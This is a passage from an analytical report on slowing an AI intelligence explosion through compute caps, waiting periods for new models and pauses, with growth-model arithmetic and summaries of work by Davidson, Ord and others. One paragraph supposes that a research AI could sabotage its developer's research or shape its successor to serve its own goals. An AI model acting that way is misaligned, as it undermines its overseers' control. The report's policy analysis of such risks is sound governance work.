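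Of Davidson's several replies, the most important for a cap is that experiments need less compute as software improves. When efficiency doubles, the developer can run twice as many experiments with models of a given capability. Both labour and experiments then grow with A, so the condition is again r > 1 for every σ. An inference-only cap would then slow progress by the same factor throughout. With σ = 0.83, λ = 0.6 and labour at 100 times its starting level relative to experiments, that factor is 1.6 (own arithmetic).

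This reply fails if only near-frontier experiments are useful, because better software also enables larger and more capable frontier models, and the experiments have to keep up with them. Davidson answers that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen significantly over the past ten years, because training runs grew much faster than the supply of AI compute. If such experiments were the bottleneck, software progress should have slowed. This is a strong argument against a σ near 0, under which no amount of hiring could have made up for the lost experiments. It is weaker against a σ of 0.7 or 0.8, since AI companies were hiring rapidly in those years.

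He also doubts that estimates from other industries apply. These put ρ between −1.2 and −0.15, which would limit progress to between 2 and 100 times its present speed. One estimate for American manufacturing, ρ = −0.4, gives a limit of about 6 times. But the ratio of labour to capital in such data typically varies only about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The data also show the effect of hiring more workers, whereas automated researchers may be smarter and faster as well. The median guess of eight AI researchers surveyed was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

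Estimates of ρ over longer periods tend to be closer to 0, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise around a new mix of inputs. Davidson thinks fast automated researchers could reorganise in days or weeks. They could run smaller experiments, design them better and stop unpromising ones early. For these reasons, he considers a speed limit below 10 implausible and thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. He bases this on his own reasoning and conversations with AI researchers, since nobody has measured what millions of automated researchers could do with a fixed stock of chips.

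Davidson infers that compute is unlikely to block an explosion in its early stages. However, he compares how fast progress would be at different levels of labour, and it is harder to keep progress accelerating than to keep it fast. At ρ = −0.2, with labour at 100 times its starting level, 1% more labour adds only 0.28% to research effort. Progress then accelerates only if λ/β is above 3.5. At 10,000 times the starting level, λ/β has to be above 7.3 (own arithmetic). The central estimates of Ho and Whitfill are far below both values. So unless experiments also come to need less compute, ρ = −0.2 allows fast progress but probably not accelerating progress. Davidson gives a probability of 10% to 40% that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

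### What inference costs can show

AI companies' accounts could narrow the range. If a company minimises its costs, 1% more of an input raises research effort by 1% times that input's share of research spending. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on inference's share. If it is 10%, a tenfold cut in research inference would slow progress by a factor of 1.15 at σ = 1 and λ = 0.6. At a share of 50%, the factor would be 2.0 (own arithmetic).

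The inference share also helps determine how strong the feedback loop is. In their model, a more capable AI system is worth some number of extra copies of the old one, and extra copies raise research effort in proportion to the inference share. They estimate that acceleration sustains itself if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks, raises research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that the actual gain since the launch of coding agents is 9% per point, and they think it has been rising.

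One index point is worth the equivalent of 16% to 35% more copies, according to an estimate from older data. Even at the top of that range, inference would have to account for about half of research spending before the feedback loop could sustain itself (own arithmetic). A company that spends little on research inference therefore has a weak loop and would lose little under an inference cap. If inference's share of spending rises, the loop becomes more dangerous and the cap has more effect.

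Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running automated researchers. Cunningham and colleagues would like companies to randomly vary how much labour and experiment compute teams get, to measure directly how well one substitutes for the other. Since that is expensive, they suggest asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

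### Moving chips to where the cap doesn't apply

The analysis so far has assumed that the chips a cap takes from automated researchers stand idle. A developer would rather use them for experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves the division of compute between such uses to future research, but the formula for two inputs gives a first estimate.

Suppose a developer splits its research compute equally between running AI researchers and running experiments, which is the best split at σ = 1 with equal weights. A cap that cuts research inference tenfold frees 45% of the research compute. Moving that compute to experiments nearly doubles them and reduces the slowdown from a factor of 2.0 to 1.6. If experiments instead have two-thirds of the weight and started with two-thirds of the compute, moving the freed compute reduces the slowdown from 1.6 to 1.4 (own arithmetic).

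If σ is below 1, a developer would move chips from AI researchers to experiments even without a cap, because better software makes labour abundant and an extra chip then adds more in an experiment. With σ at 0.5, equal weights and an equal initial split, the developer would choose to use only a tenth of its original research inference once efficiency had risen about 360-fold (own arithmetic). This assumes that experiments don't come to need less compute. From then on, a cap fixed at a tenth of the original research inference would no longer restrict the developer.

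A cap on all of a developer's inference also frees chips that serve customers. Suppose 60% of a developer's compute serves customers, 10% runs automated researchers and 30% goes to experiments and training. A cap that cuts inference tenfold reduces it from 70% of the developer's compute to 7%, and the other 63% can move to experiments. The table shows the results for σ = 1, equal weights and λ = 0.6. The division of compute is hypothetical, and the results are this report's own calculations.

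| How the developer uses its remaining inference | Pace of software progress compared with before the cap |
|---|---|
| Cuts customers and researchers tenfold each | 0.70 |
| Half for customers, half for researchers | 1.02 |
| All for researchers | 1.26 |

In the last two rows, the cap speeds up software progress. Before the cap, serving customers was the most profitable use for most of the chips. The cap prohibits most of that use, so research becomes the best remaining use. The developer would lose at least nine-tenths of its customer inference and probably most of its revenue, so it could only continue while investors or a government funded it. A developer that expected to reach much more capable AI within a year might find such backers. In practice, fewer chips would move to research, because some that are good at serving customers are poorly suited to training.

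A regulator can stop developers from moving compute into experiments by capping all research compute, as felipecalerof proposes, and could limit relabelling by requiring a minimum share for outside customers. If the regulator instead caps all operations on a developer's chips, the developer can still use its whole allowance for research. In the invented example, a cap that cut total compute tenfold would then leave the developer with a quarter of its old research compute, and progress would slow by a factor of 2.3 instead of 4 (own arithmetic).

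### When training runs the model

Any rule that treats inference and training differently has to account for reinforcement learning, which involves both. Chan and colleagues describe how models in fields such as mathematics and coding now generate their own attempts at a problem and learn from whether those attempts succeed. Generating an attempt is inference, the same computation as answering a customer. The developer then trains the model by adjusting its weights to make successful attempts more likely.

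By a common rule of thumb, learning from a token takes about three times as many operations as generating it. If the developer learns once from every attempt, generation accounts for about a quarter of the operations. If it discards nine attempts out of ten, generation accounts for more than three-quarters (own arithmetic). A cap could therefore cover a small part of this training or most of it, depending on the legal definition of inference.

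Counting generation during training as inference would extend the cap to the production of new models. Developers would then have to divide one allowance between running current AI researchers and training new models. This would slow research more than the two-input formula suggests, because it would also cut part of K. The cap would apply equally to reinforcement learning that makes a model safer or more useful to customers.

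Exempting generation during training would leave a large loophole in the cap. A developer could give an automated researcher a real research problem, score the result and use the score to adjust the weights. The whole task would then count as training, and the developer would keep the code and the findings. AI research suits this arrangement well because, as Chan and colleagues note, agents can rapidly test a change and see whether it speeds up their own progress. A developer could even adjust the weights so slightly that the model hardly changed, just to qualify for the exemption.

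Ordinary experiments raise the same difficulty. After training a small model to test an idea, researchers run it on benchmarks to see whether it improved. Some experiments consist entirely of running models, for example to produce synthetic training data or to test a faster way of serving them. An inspector who looked only at the operations would class all of this as inference. To class it by purpose, as experimentation, the inspector would have to rely on the developer's account of what each job was for.

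A cap that counted all compute except what is used to serve customers would spare the regulator from having to separate inference from training. But work for customers can also produce training data. A developer that answers a customer's coding question can keep the exchange, check whether the code ran and later train on the answers that worked. The regulator would have to decide whether generating those answers counted as serving customers, research or both.

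## The minimum time between model generations

In the smooth growth model, every improvement immediately helps to produce the next one. In practice, before a new system can do any research, a developer has to find an improvement, build it into the system and test the result. Ord calls the calendar time for one turn of this feedback loop the generation time, a term he borrows from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

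Generation time depends on what the AI is improving. Ord estimates that designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades, and designing a better pretraining process (the first, long stage of training a model) takes months. Designing a better scaffold, the program that gives a model its instructions and tools, can take seconds. But a scaffold is only a small part of what makes a system good at research, so Ord expects improvements to the scaffold alone to run out quickly.

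### When infinitely many turns fit into a finite time

Let Tₙ be the time that turn n takes, and let Aₙ be the level of the software after n turns. Ord proves that A goes to infinity by a finite date if, and only if, two conditions hold:

- The sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite.
- Aₙ eventually passes every level if the turns continue.

The proof has two cases. If the sum is infinite, only finitely many turns have finished by any given date, and each has added a finite amount, so A is still finite. If the sum is finite, infinitely many turns finish before some date, and by then A has passed every level.

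Infinitely many turns fit into a finite time only if the turns shorten quickly enough. If the first turn takes a year and each later turn takes half as long as the one before, the total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which never exceeds two years. If instead the second turn takes half a year, the third a third of a year, the fourth a quarter, and so on, the turns still shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit. The third and fourth together take more than half a year, as do the next four, the next eight, and so on. Ten turns take 2.9 years, a thousand take 7.5 and a million take 14.4 (own arithmetic).

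The gain from each turn has surprisingly little effect on whether A becomes infinite at a finite date. In one of Ord's examples, every turn multiplies A by 2^A, but turn n takes 1/n of a year, and A never becomes infinite at a finite date. In another, turn n adds only 1/n to A but takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 of a year, and A becomes infinite after about a century (own arithmetic). A government can therefore learn little about the next decade from the theorem alone.

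In the smooth model, returns to software research (r) above 1 lead to infinite efficiency at a finite date. The theorem rules this out if every turn takes at least some fixed minimum time, though growth can still accelerate. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. He considers it plausible that growth would accelerate while automation shortened each turn from human to machine speed, continue at a fast but constant percentage rate once turns could get no shorter, and level off as the software neared its limits.

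Generation time is also different from doubling time, the statistic that most forecasts report. If each generation takes a year but brings a larger gain than the last, the doubling time falls while the generation time stays the same. A government that tracked only doubling times could not tell whether generations were getting shorter or bringing larger gains.

### How a rate cap lengthens each turn

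A rate cap creates no minimum time between model generations if the computation needed to build each successor keeps shrinking, as it might if software kept improving. Suppose generation n takes Wₙ operations to build and the developer's chips perform C operations per second. Building it then takes Wₙ/C seconds. A cap that cuts the rate k-fold raises this to k × Wₙ/C, and so multiplies the total time for all generations by k. If infinitely many generations would have fitted into two years without the cap, a tenfold cap would stretch the total to twenty years, but infinitely many would still fit.

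If W can't fall below some minimum, the shortest possible turn takes that minimum divided by C, and the cap makes it k times as long. If a loop's shortest turn is one month and each turn doubles efficiency, a loop running at that speed improves efficiency about 4,000-fold a year. Under a tenfold cap, each doubling takes ten months and efficiency grows about 2.3-fold a year (own arithmetic). That is slower than the threefold annual growth that the earlier examples assumed before automation.

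A cap slows work by the full factor of k only when the work requires a fixed number of operations, such as a training run of a given size. Research takes only k^λ times as long. If research filled the whole month and λ were 0.6, a tenfold cap would lengthen the turn to about four months, and efficiency would still grow about eightfold a year. The cap doesn't lengthen steps that don't depend on computation, such as human review or a safety test of fixed length. If those steps took a quarter of the month and training took the rest, the capped turn would last 7.75 months, and efficiency would grow about 2.9-fold a year (this report's calculation).

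Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models the same delay with a smooth equation, in which a gain in AI's research ability raises research productivity only after a development cycle of length τ (tau). Gains compound from cycle to cycle if a reproduction number, much like the one epidemiologists use for infections, is above 1, and fade if it is below 1. This number is the strength of the feedback, reduced by losses between the research and the finished system, divided by the rate at which further progress becomes harder. In his basic model, it doesn't depend on the speed of research, so a cap that only slows research doesn't change it.

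Faster research speeds up the compounding, but only to a limit. The growth rate of a small gain can't exceed the natural logarithm of the reproduction number, divided by τ. With a reproduction number of 2 and a τ of half a year, a gain can double at most once every half-year, however many researchers the developer runs.

If a developer is close to that limit, a cap on its researchers slows compounding less. With the same reproduction number and cycle, suppose research is so fast that, without feedback, rising difficulty would halve its productivity every 13 days. Slowing that research tenfold slows compounding only 1.7-fold. If research started out slower, with a halving time of about four months, the same cut would slow compounding 4.5-fold (own arithmetic). Ordinary progress slows tenfold in both cases. A cap that also covers training and testing can lengthen the cycle, which lowers the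 limit on compounding.

### Training each new model from scratch

Better software may not help until a developer has trained a new model with it, and training takes time. Tom Davidson's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), which he calls a rough research note, concludes that retraining would slow the acceleration of software progress but not stop it.

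He argues that a developer can use better training methods either to train a more capable model with the same computation or to train an equally capable model with less computation and in less time. On his median estimate, software has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. For the whole cycle to go twice as fast, training also has to take half as long, which takes one more doubling. Each doubling of the cycle's pace therefore takes six software doublings instead of five, about 20% more. In a much more explosive case, where one doubling would have been enough, retraining raises the requirement to two.

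Davidson also built a spreadsheet model, in which the delay is much longer. It starts with an AI that can do all AI research and took 100 days to train. Software progress is by then already about ten times as fast as in early 2025. The developer then uses half of its computation for research and half to keep retraining the AI. The table shows how many months pass before capability becomes infinite in the model.

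| Doublings of software needed to double the pace | Without retraining | With retraining, first run 100 days | With retraining, first run 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

In the spreadsheet, retraining makes the explosion last two to three and a half times as long. This increase is larger than the simpler argument's 20% because the spreadsheet's explosion starts suddenly, while training runs are still long. The simpler argument assumes that developers have already been shortening their runs as software progress sped up. Which estimate is closer depends on how abruptly full automation arrives.

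Neither calculation includes a minimum generation time. The spreadsheet updates the AI continually, so each small improvement feeds back almost at once, which is why capability can still become infinite. Davidson also assumes that developers can shorten a training run by spreading it over enough chips, and says that retraining could cause a much longer delay if they can't. Ord expects training times to reach a limit eventually, which would end any growth towards infinity.

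If a rate cap covered training and cut the rate of computation tenfold, a 100-day run would take 1,000 days, or about 2.7 years. To get back to 100 days, the developer would need a tenfold gain in training efficiency, a little over three doublings, and could use none of it to make the model more capable (own arithmetic). A cap on inference alone would not lengthen the run unless it counted the attempts that a model generates during reinforcement learning.

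Developers can also improve an AI without retraining it from scratch. Davidson mentions better prompts, better use of tools, more efficient ways of running a model and perhaps fine-tuning. His spreadsheet leaves these out, and he accepts that they could allow a very fast takeoff. Each round of these improvements takes little time, so a cap on training would do little to slow them.

There are few published figures on generation time. Davidson wrote in March 2025 that training a leading model took about three months and that one to two years passed between releases of frontier models. Neither figure is quite a generation time, because the first omits the research that precedes training and the second may include delays unrelated to research. A company can use a model internally long before selling it. Burtsev assumes half a year, which he considers plausible. Ord suggests requiring frontier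 developers to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

### A waiting period for new models

A government could instead set a minimum time directly. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed that companies use only models that finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine, to conduct or assist AI research. The rule would apply to American companies and might be extended to other countries. The Project spent about a week on the proposal and describes its ideas as tentative. A more complicated version would limit the capability of models used for research and might raise that limit over time.

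The Project gives several reasons for the waiting period besides a longer takeoff. It would delay the point at which an AI doing research was capable enough to sabotage that research or to make its successor serve the AI's own goals. Companies would also probably release models to the public before using them for their own research, which would give society more time to respond. The rule would have its largest effect if takeoff was going to be fast, so people who doubt that AI can rapidly improve itself might accept it because they would expect it to have little effect.

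Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, made a related suggestion in June 2026, in a thread that Willison (2026) quoted. Howard opposes slowing AI's self-improvement, but argues that if a company wants a slowdown and has the best model, it should prevent its own staff from using that model for frontier research. This would also keep the leader from pulling further ahead. The restriction would have no fixed waiting period, because it would end as soon as a rival released a better model.

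If a rule makes an AI wait nine months before it can help with research, and training its successor takes another three, a new generation can arrive at most once a year. Better software can shorten the training but not the wait. By Ord's theorem, growth under such a rule can't become infinite in finite time, however large r is.

But the rule limits the number of turns, not the gain from each. While the newest model waits, older ones keep working, and the developer can build everything they discover into the next model. The table shows how much this matters in the earlier example, with λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 and efficiency at first doubling about every four weeks. The times are this report's own calculations, which assume that each gain in efficiency enlarges the research workforce only nine months later and that training takes no extra time. They are counted from the day the first fully automated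 researchers start work.

| Rule | Years to a tenfold gain | Thousandfold gain | Millionfold gain | Billionfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Tenfold rate cap | 0.93 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Nine-month wait | 0.49 | 1.9 | 3.6 | 4.9 |

Progress is faster under the waiting period than under the rate cap for roughly the first three years, until efficiency has grown about 100,000-fold, and slower after that. Efficiency becomes infinite after 1.1 years without any rule and after 4.5 years under the rate cap, but never under the waiting period. The waiting period also delays the start by nine months, because it applies to the first fully automated researchers too.

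In this example, efficiency grows 18-fold in the first nine months under the waiting period, then 12-fold, 15-fold, 21-fold, 31-fold and 48-fold in the next five nine-month periods (own arithmetic). The gain falls at first because the workforce stays the same size for nine months while the problems get harder. It then rises because each period starts with a much larger workforce than the last. To limit total progress, a government would also have to restrict the gain in each period. Monthly limits on capability increases or compulsory pauses at set levels of capability, both of which Ord mentions, could do this.

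In its own modelling, the Project also found that the waiting period would allow faster progress at low levels of capability, and slower progress at high ones, than a rule reserving most of a company's compute for customers and safety research. The Project thinks slowing down is most valuable late in an intelligence explosion, when the risks are greater and more capable AIs can help with safety research. It still considers the waiting period worse than a well-run system of risk limits, under which outside assessors would judge how dangerous each company's work was.

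Ord warns that ruling out infinite growth doesn't make progress safe. If automation made AI research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade's worth of human-only progress. Companies and governments would have a tenth of the time to notice problems and respond. In the example with a nine-month wait, even the slowest period brings a 12-fold gain, about three times the pace before automation (own arithmetic).

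The rule is harder to enforce than a count of operations because auditors would have to look at what a model was doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. The Project thinks they could learn to do this with practice. Ideally, the Project would exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but it would drop the exemptions if companies exploited them, for example by describing an experiment on a better training method as a safety study. One alternative is to reserve a share of computation for safety research with published results, and forbid companies from using newer models for safety research with the rest of the computation.

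The definition of a model's age is another weak point. A reader of the AI Futures Project's post objected that it would be hard to say when training ends. If further training doesn't restart the nine-month wait, a company can keep improving an old model and use it immediately. If any change to the weights restarts the wait, a company can't fix a minor fault without losing the use of that model for nine months. Neither definition covers improvements outside the weights. A company could give a nine-month-old model better tools, or find a more efficient way to run it, and enlarge its research workforce the same day. The times in the bottom row of the table are too long to the extent that efficiency gains come from such changes.

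The same reader worried that capabilities would build up without real-world evidence of whether the models behave as intended. Public release during the nine months would provide some of that evidence, but less evidence of how a model behaves when it does AI research inside the company that built it, which is the use the rule postpones.

Enforcement also depends on auditors' access to the companies. The Project calls for them to have about the same access as employees, and cites METR's access at Anthropic as a precedent. Another reader pointed out that this access is voluntary, so a company could withdraw it just when an audit threatened to delay its research. A third compared this with banking, where examiners have a legal right of entry.

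## A later start or a longer takeoff

A rate cap can delay the date at which AI labour matches human labour, slow the growth that follows, or both. How much it does of each depends on when the cap starts and ends. The growth model used so far mostly assumes full automation, so estimating when takeoff starts requires adding a term for human researchers.

### A cap in force before automation

Let H be the labour of a developer's human staff, which stays constant here, and suppose AI labour can replace it one for one. Total labour is then L = H + C × A, and the equation for software progress becomes:

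dA/dt = δ × (H + C × A)^λ × A^(1−β)

Takeoff starts when C × A = H, which happens when efficiency reaches H/C. A cap that cuts C to C/k raises this threshold to k × H/C. Under a tenfold cap, a developer needs software ten times as efficient before its AI labour matches its staff's, and until then people do most of the work of finding the improvements.

The cap also slows the climb after that. Let B = A/k, which is the efficiency at which an uncapped developer would have the same AI labour. Under the cap, the equation becomes:

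dB/dt = k^(−β) × δ × (H + C × B)^λ × B^(1−β)

This is the uncapped equation with an extra factor of k^(−β), so the climb from parity to any given multiple of human labour takes k^β times as long. When the two developers have the same amount of labour, the capped one has already used up more of the easy ideas. This factor differs from the earlier k^λ because it applies to developers with equal labour rather than equally efficient software.

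As an example, let λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 and k = 10. Suppose the cap takes effect on the day AI labour would have matched human labour, and that people alone would be tripling efficiency each year at that point. The delay is the time the capped developer needs to make its software ten times as efficient:

delay = ∫ dA / (δ × (H + C × A/k)^λ × A^(1−β)), from A = H/C to A = k × H/C

This comes to 3.2 years. People alone would need 3.9 years for the same gain, but the remaining AI labour, which grows from a tenth of human labour to an equal amount, saves about nine months. The climb then takes 3.2 times as long as it would without the cap. The match between this factor and the 3.2-year delay is a coincidence. The table counts years from the day the cap takes effect, and all its figures are this report's own calculations.

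| AI labour as a multiple of human labour | No cap | Tenfold cap | Years added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 8.1 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 12.7 | 9.7 |

By the time AI labour reaches ten times human labour, the later start and the slower climb have each contributed about half of the added time. At higher ratios, the slower climb accounts for most of it. Even without a cap, progress is slower here than in the earlier thousandfold example. That example assumed that automation makes research eight times as fast on its first day. Here, total labour doubles when AI labour equals human labour, which makes research only 1.5 times as fast.

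Both effects are larger if ideas get harder to find more quickly. With β = 0.75, the delay is 4.4 years and the climb takes 5.6 times as long. Introducing the cap earlier changes the result much less. If it takes effect when AI labour is a tenth of human labour, the delay grows only from 3.2 to 3.4 years (own arithmetic), because AI was doing little of the research in the extra period.

How much AI contributes to research before full automation is uncertain. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) predicts full automation of coding about three to five years later than an earlier model by the same group, largely because it predicts a smaller speedup from partly automated research. If that is right, a cap on AI labour alone would have little effect until shortly before takeoff. A cap that also covers experiments would slow human researchers too, so it would start to matter sooner.

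### A cap imposed during takeoff

Once research is fully automated, a cap can slow only what remains of the climb. In the thousandfold example, a tenfold cap makes each remaining step take four times as long. The table shows how much the timing matters (own calculations).

| When the tenfold cap applies | Years to a thousandfold gain | Years added |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.57 | 0 |
| From the start | 2.3 | 1.7 |
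| Only until efficiency has risen a hundredfold | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Only after efficiency has risen a hundredfold | 1.0 | 0.44 |
| From six months after the start | 0.77 | 0.20 |

The late caps add little because progress accelerates in this example, so the last tenfold gain takes less time than the first, and multiplying a shorter time by four adds less. If progress slows down instead, later gains take longer. With β = 0.75, a cap imposed after the hundredfold gain adds 1.9 years, almost half of the 4.1 years that a cap from the start would add (own arithmetic). A late cap is therefore least useful when progress accelerates, which is the case that worries governments most.

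In the last row, a regulator acts six months after full automation, by which time software has become about 330 times as efficient. The cap then adds ten weeks. Six months would be quick for a new law. One reader of the AI Futures Project's August 2026 post on pacing estimated that an enforceable American rule would take four to six years, including the time to pass legislation, create an agency and consult the public on the details. The companies could then ask a court to suspend it. Another reader replied that Congress has passed emergency bills within days, as it did after the September 2001 attacks. The Project thinks the government could require companies to slow down with little preparation.

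A legislature could avoid some of this lag by passing a rule in advance that applies only once a threshold is crossed. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposed this approach to pacing. The government would specify which kinds of automated research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that exceeded a threshold would have incentives to move compute and staff to serving customers, making AI safer or helping society withstand misuse. Like the nine-month waiting period, such a rule might be acceptable to people who expect no acceleration, because they would expect it never to apply.

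The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing should start by roughly the time an AI can fully automate software engineering, which its members' median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. Its members disagree about whether to start now. According to the Project, an earlier start would delay that milestone but lengthen the takeoff after it by less than a later start would. A government that waits could miss the milestone or change its mind before it arrives. An early start would give regulators practice and set a precedent, so the Project supports trying moderate limits immediately.

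### When the cap ends

If λ = 0.6, lifting a tenfold cap immediately makes software progress four times as fast. If the developer has the same chips as before, this only restores the pace it would have had at that level of efficiency without a cap. The developer remains behind where it would have been if there had been no cap, so lifting the cap doesn't undo the delay.

If the developer kept buying chips during the cap, progress after the cap lapses is faster than it would ever have been without it. Suppose the cap in the thousandfold example lapses after a year, when software has become 12 times as efficient. With the original chips, the pace jumps fourfold and the rest of the thousandfold gain takes 16 weeks. If the stock of chips doubled every six months during the cap, the developer has four times as many, the pace jumps ninefold, and the rest takes about seven weeks. The thousandfold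 gain then comes seven months later than it would have with no cap, instead of nine (own arithmetic). The extra chips shorten the delay by only two months, but they more than halve the time the government has to react during the later and more dangerous part.

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* examines a more extreme case. Under Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, the United States and China would agree to pause software progress from about 2030 while the supply of chips keeps growing. Total compute would rise about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. The explosion would therefore be 25 times as fast if the agreement collapsed in 2033, and about 600 times as fast if it collapsed in 2040. An explosion that would have lasted a year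 could last two weeks after a collapse in 2033, or less than a day after one in 2040.

With λ = 0.6 and no other limits, the two factors would be 16 and 250 (own arithmetic), so the result doesn't depend on the Project's particular estimate, though it does depend on extending a simple formula over four orders of magnitude. A reader responding to *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objected that some steps take time however much compute a developer has. If a trial takes a week to produce a result, nobody can use that result to plan the next trial sooner. To compress a year of research into a day, a developer would have to find a way around nearly all such delays at once, without time to check that it worked. This makes the factor of 600 doubtful. The factor of 25 is less implausible, though a year of progress in two weeks would still leave room for only two such trials in sequence.

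Accumulated chips could also cause an explosion that would otherwise not have happened. Even if a shortage of compute for experiments would have held back software progress in 2030, a hundred times as many chips might remove that limit. Forethought argues that making an explosion faster changes little for someone who already thinks it would almost certainly be fatal, but the build-up could make matters much worse for someone who expects compute to be a bottleneck and puts the risk at 10%.

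#### Software and data held in reserve

A developer can store up software as well as chips. Under Plan A, companies would publish new algorithms, and an international body would decide which were too dangerous to use. Anyone who broke the agreement could start using all the banned algorithms almost immediately. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* ranks unused software efficiency as the largest of the reserves that make a takeoff faster, and the one developers would use up first.

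A rate cap doesn't prohibit any algorithm, so this particular reserve needn't build up, but the cap creates another one. In the example of a cap in force before automation, the capped developer's software at parity is ten times as efficient as an uncapped developer's would have been at parity. If the government lifts the cap on that day, AI labour jumps from one to ten times human labour. Without the cap, that climb would have taken a year and a half. The cap has delayed reaching the tenfold level by 1.6 years, but it has also removed the gradual transition during which people might have learned to manage automated research (own arithmetic).

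Even a complete ban on AI research wouldn't stop people from improving efficiency. The AI Futures Project considers this one of the two main weaknesses of a temporary pause in which companies may use their chips only to serve customers. If efficiency initially triples each year and ideas get harder to find at β = 0.5, software becomes about 4.4 times as efficient over a two-year pause. The same chips can then run 4.4 times as many AI researchers, but those researchers face harder problems, so at λ = 0.6 software progress is only about 16% faster than it would have been before the pause (own arithmetic).

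The other weakness is that companies might stockpile training data before a cap begins. A developer that expects a cap can run its models at full speed beforehand and store their attempts at mathematics or coding problems. It can then train on the successful attempts during the cap or after it ends. If the cap cuts the computation used to produce such data to a tenth, one month of production before the cap yields as much data as ten months under it. The stockpile probably loses value as models improve, because a better model learns less from an older model's attempts.

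A customer could also produce the data during the pause and sell it to the developer. To prevent this, the Project would forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on records of their customers' use. These rules don't cover data that a company generated before they took effect.

#### Limiting chips instead of their use

A government can avoid the build-up by limiting the number of chips as well as their use. Forethought suggests starting this way, by banning new chips and chip factories and making slow progress through software. But extra compute may allow safer designs. A company with plenty of chips can use large models that reason in readable text. With fewer chips, it may have to use smaller models that reason in internal numbers nobody can read. Better software also leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does.

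Forethought is unsure which approach is safer, but argues that a mistake is easier to correct if governments begin by freezing hardware. They can allow more chips later, whereas getting rid of valuable data centres would be very hard.

Plan A relies on a threat to destroy data centres. American data centres would be in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that each country could destroy the other's data centres if that country broke the agreement. Forethought doubts that a government would carry out the threat, because the government would expect to lose its own data centres in return and would also have to destroy the other side's chip factories and robots to prevent rapid rebuilding. Taking a few days to deliberate might be too slow.

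An inference cap that applies only to research has the same problem on a smaller scale. The developer's chips keep serving customers, the revenue pays for more chips, and all of them are available for research as soon as the cap ends. A cap on all operations gives the developer less reason to buy chips it can't use, unless it expects the cap to end soon. Lifting either kind of cap in stages would avoid a sudden jump, but that is unlikely to happen if the agreement collapses.

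### Slower growth in compute

A regulator could also let research compute keep growing, but from a lower level or at a lower rate. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) studied how AI progress would change if compute grew more slowly for ordinary commercial reasons. They measured progress by METR's time horizon, at success rates of 50% and 80%.

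In their model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency follows the usual equation for software progress, except that compute for experiments replaces research labour. If that compute grows at a steady rate, efficiency eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. Since the horizon and research compute both grew steadily between 2019 and 2025, horizon growth has to be proportional to growth in research compute. If compute grows half as fast, so does the horizon. In a version that also includes human researchers, halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by about 45%.

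Because the main model leaves out research labour, it rules out an explosion driven by software alone, and a cap on automated researchers would have no effect in it. A cap on experiments and training would have one of three effects, depending on its form:

- A one-off tenfold cut, after which compute grows at its old rate, eventually puts the developer as far behind as compute takes to grow tenfold. If compute doubles every seven months, roughly the trend that Whitfill and colleagues found for OpenAI, that is about 23 months (own arithmetic). Progress then continues at its old rate.
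- A limit on the growth rate of compute stretches progress for as long as the limit lasts.
- A fixed ceiling on FLOP/s ends exponential growth. Efficiency then rises only as a power of time, as it does under an output freeze in the model with automated researchers.

To test the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 that used the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. As the model predicts, multiplying compute by a given factor multiplied the horizon by a roughly constant factor. The fit was good over about four orders of magnitude, but the data covered only two model families, and the gains levelled off somewhat at the highest levels of compute.

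They then applied the model to OpenAI's own projection of its spending, in which the growth of compute slows from about 2028. AI would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. If extra compute yields diminishing returns, the delays are longer still. The forecasts started from a time horizon that doubled every seven months, and METR has since reported much faster doubling, so the dates are probably too late.

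Many advocates of a slowdown want a cap that affects the later stages more than the earlier ones. The cap does this in this model because growth slows partway through the climb. In an intelligence explosion, a constant cap affects the earlier stages more.

### Fixed shares of compute

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project simulated a rule that would require each company to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research with published results. That leaves at most 5% for making AI more capable, including training, experiments and automated researchers. The rule begins when AI fully automates software engineering. The Project also assumes that safety research improves capabilities as much as another 5% of compute spent on capability research would, so the simulation also applies to a rule that reserves 90% for customers and leaves 10% for capability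 research.

The Project ran its forecasting model with the median assumptions of two of its members and found that constant shares lengthen the takeoff, but that most of the added time comes at relatively low levels of capability. The equation for software progress suggests that this is because early gains take longest when progress accelerates, which is also why late caps are weak. In the thousandfold example, a tenfold cap adds about eight months to the first tenfold gain and five months to the third (own arithmetic).

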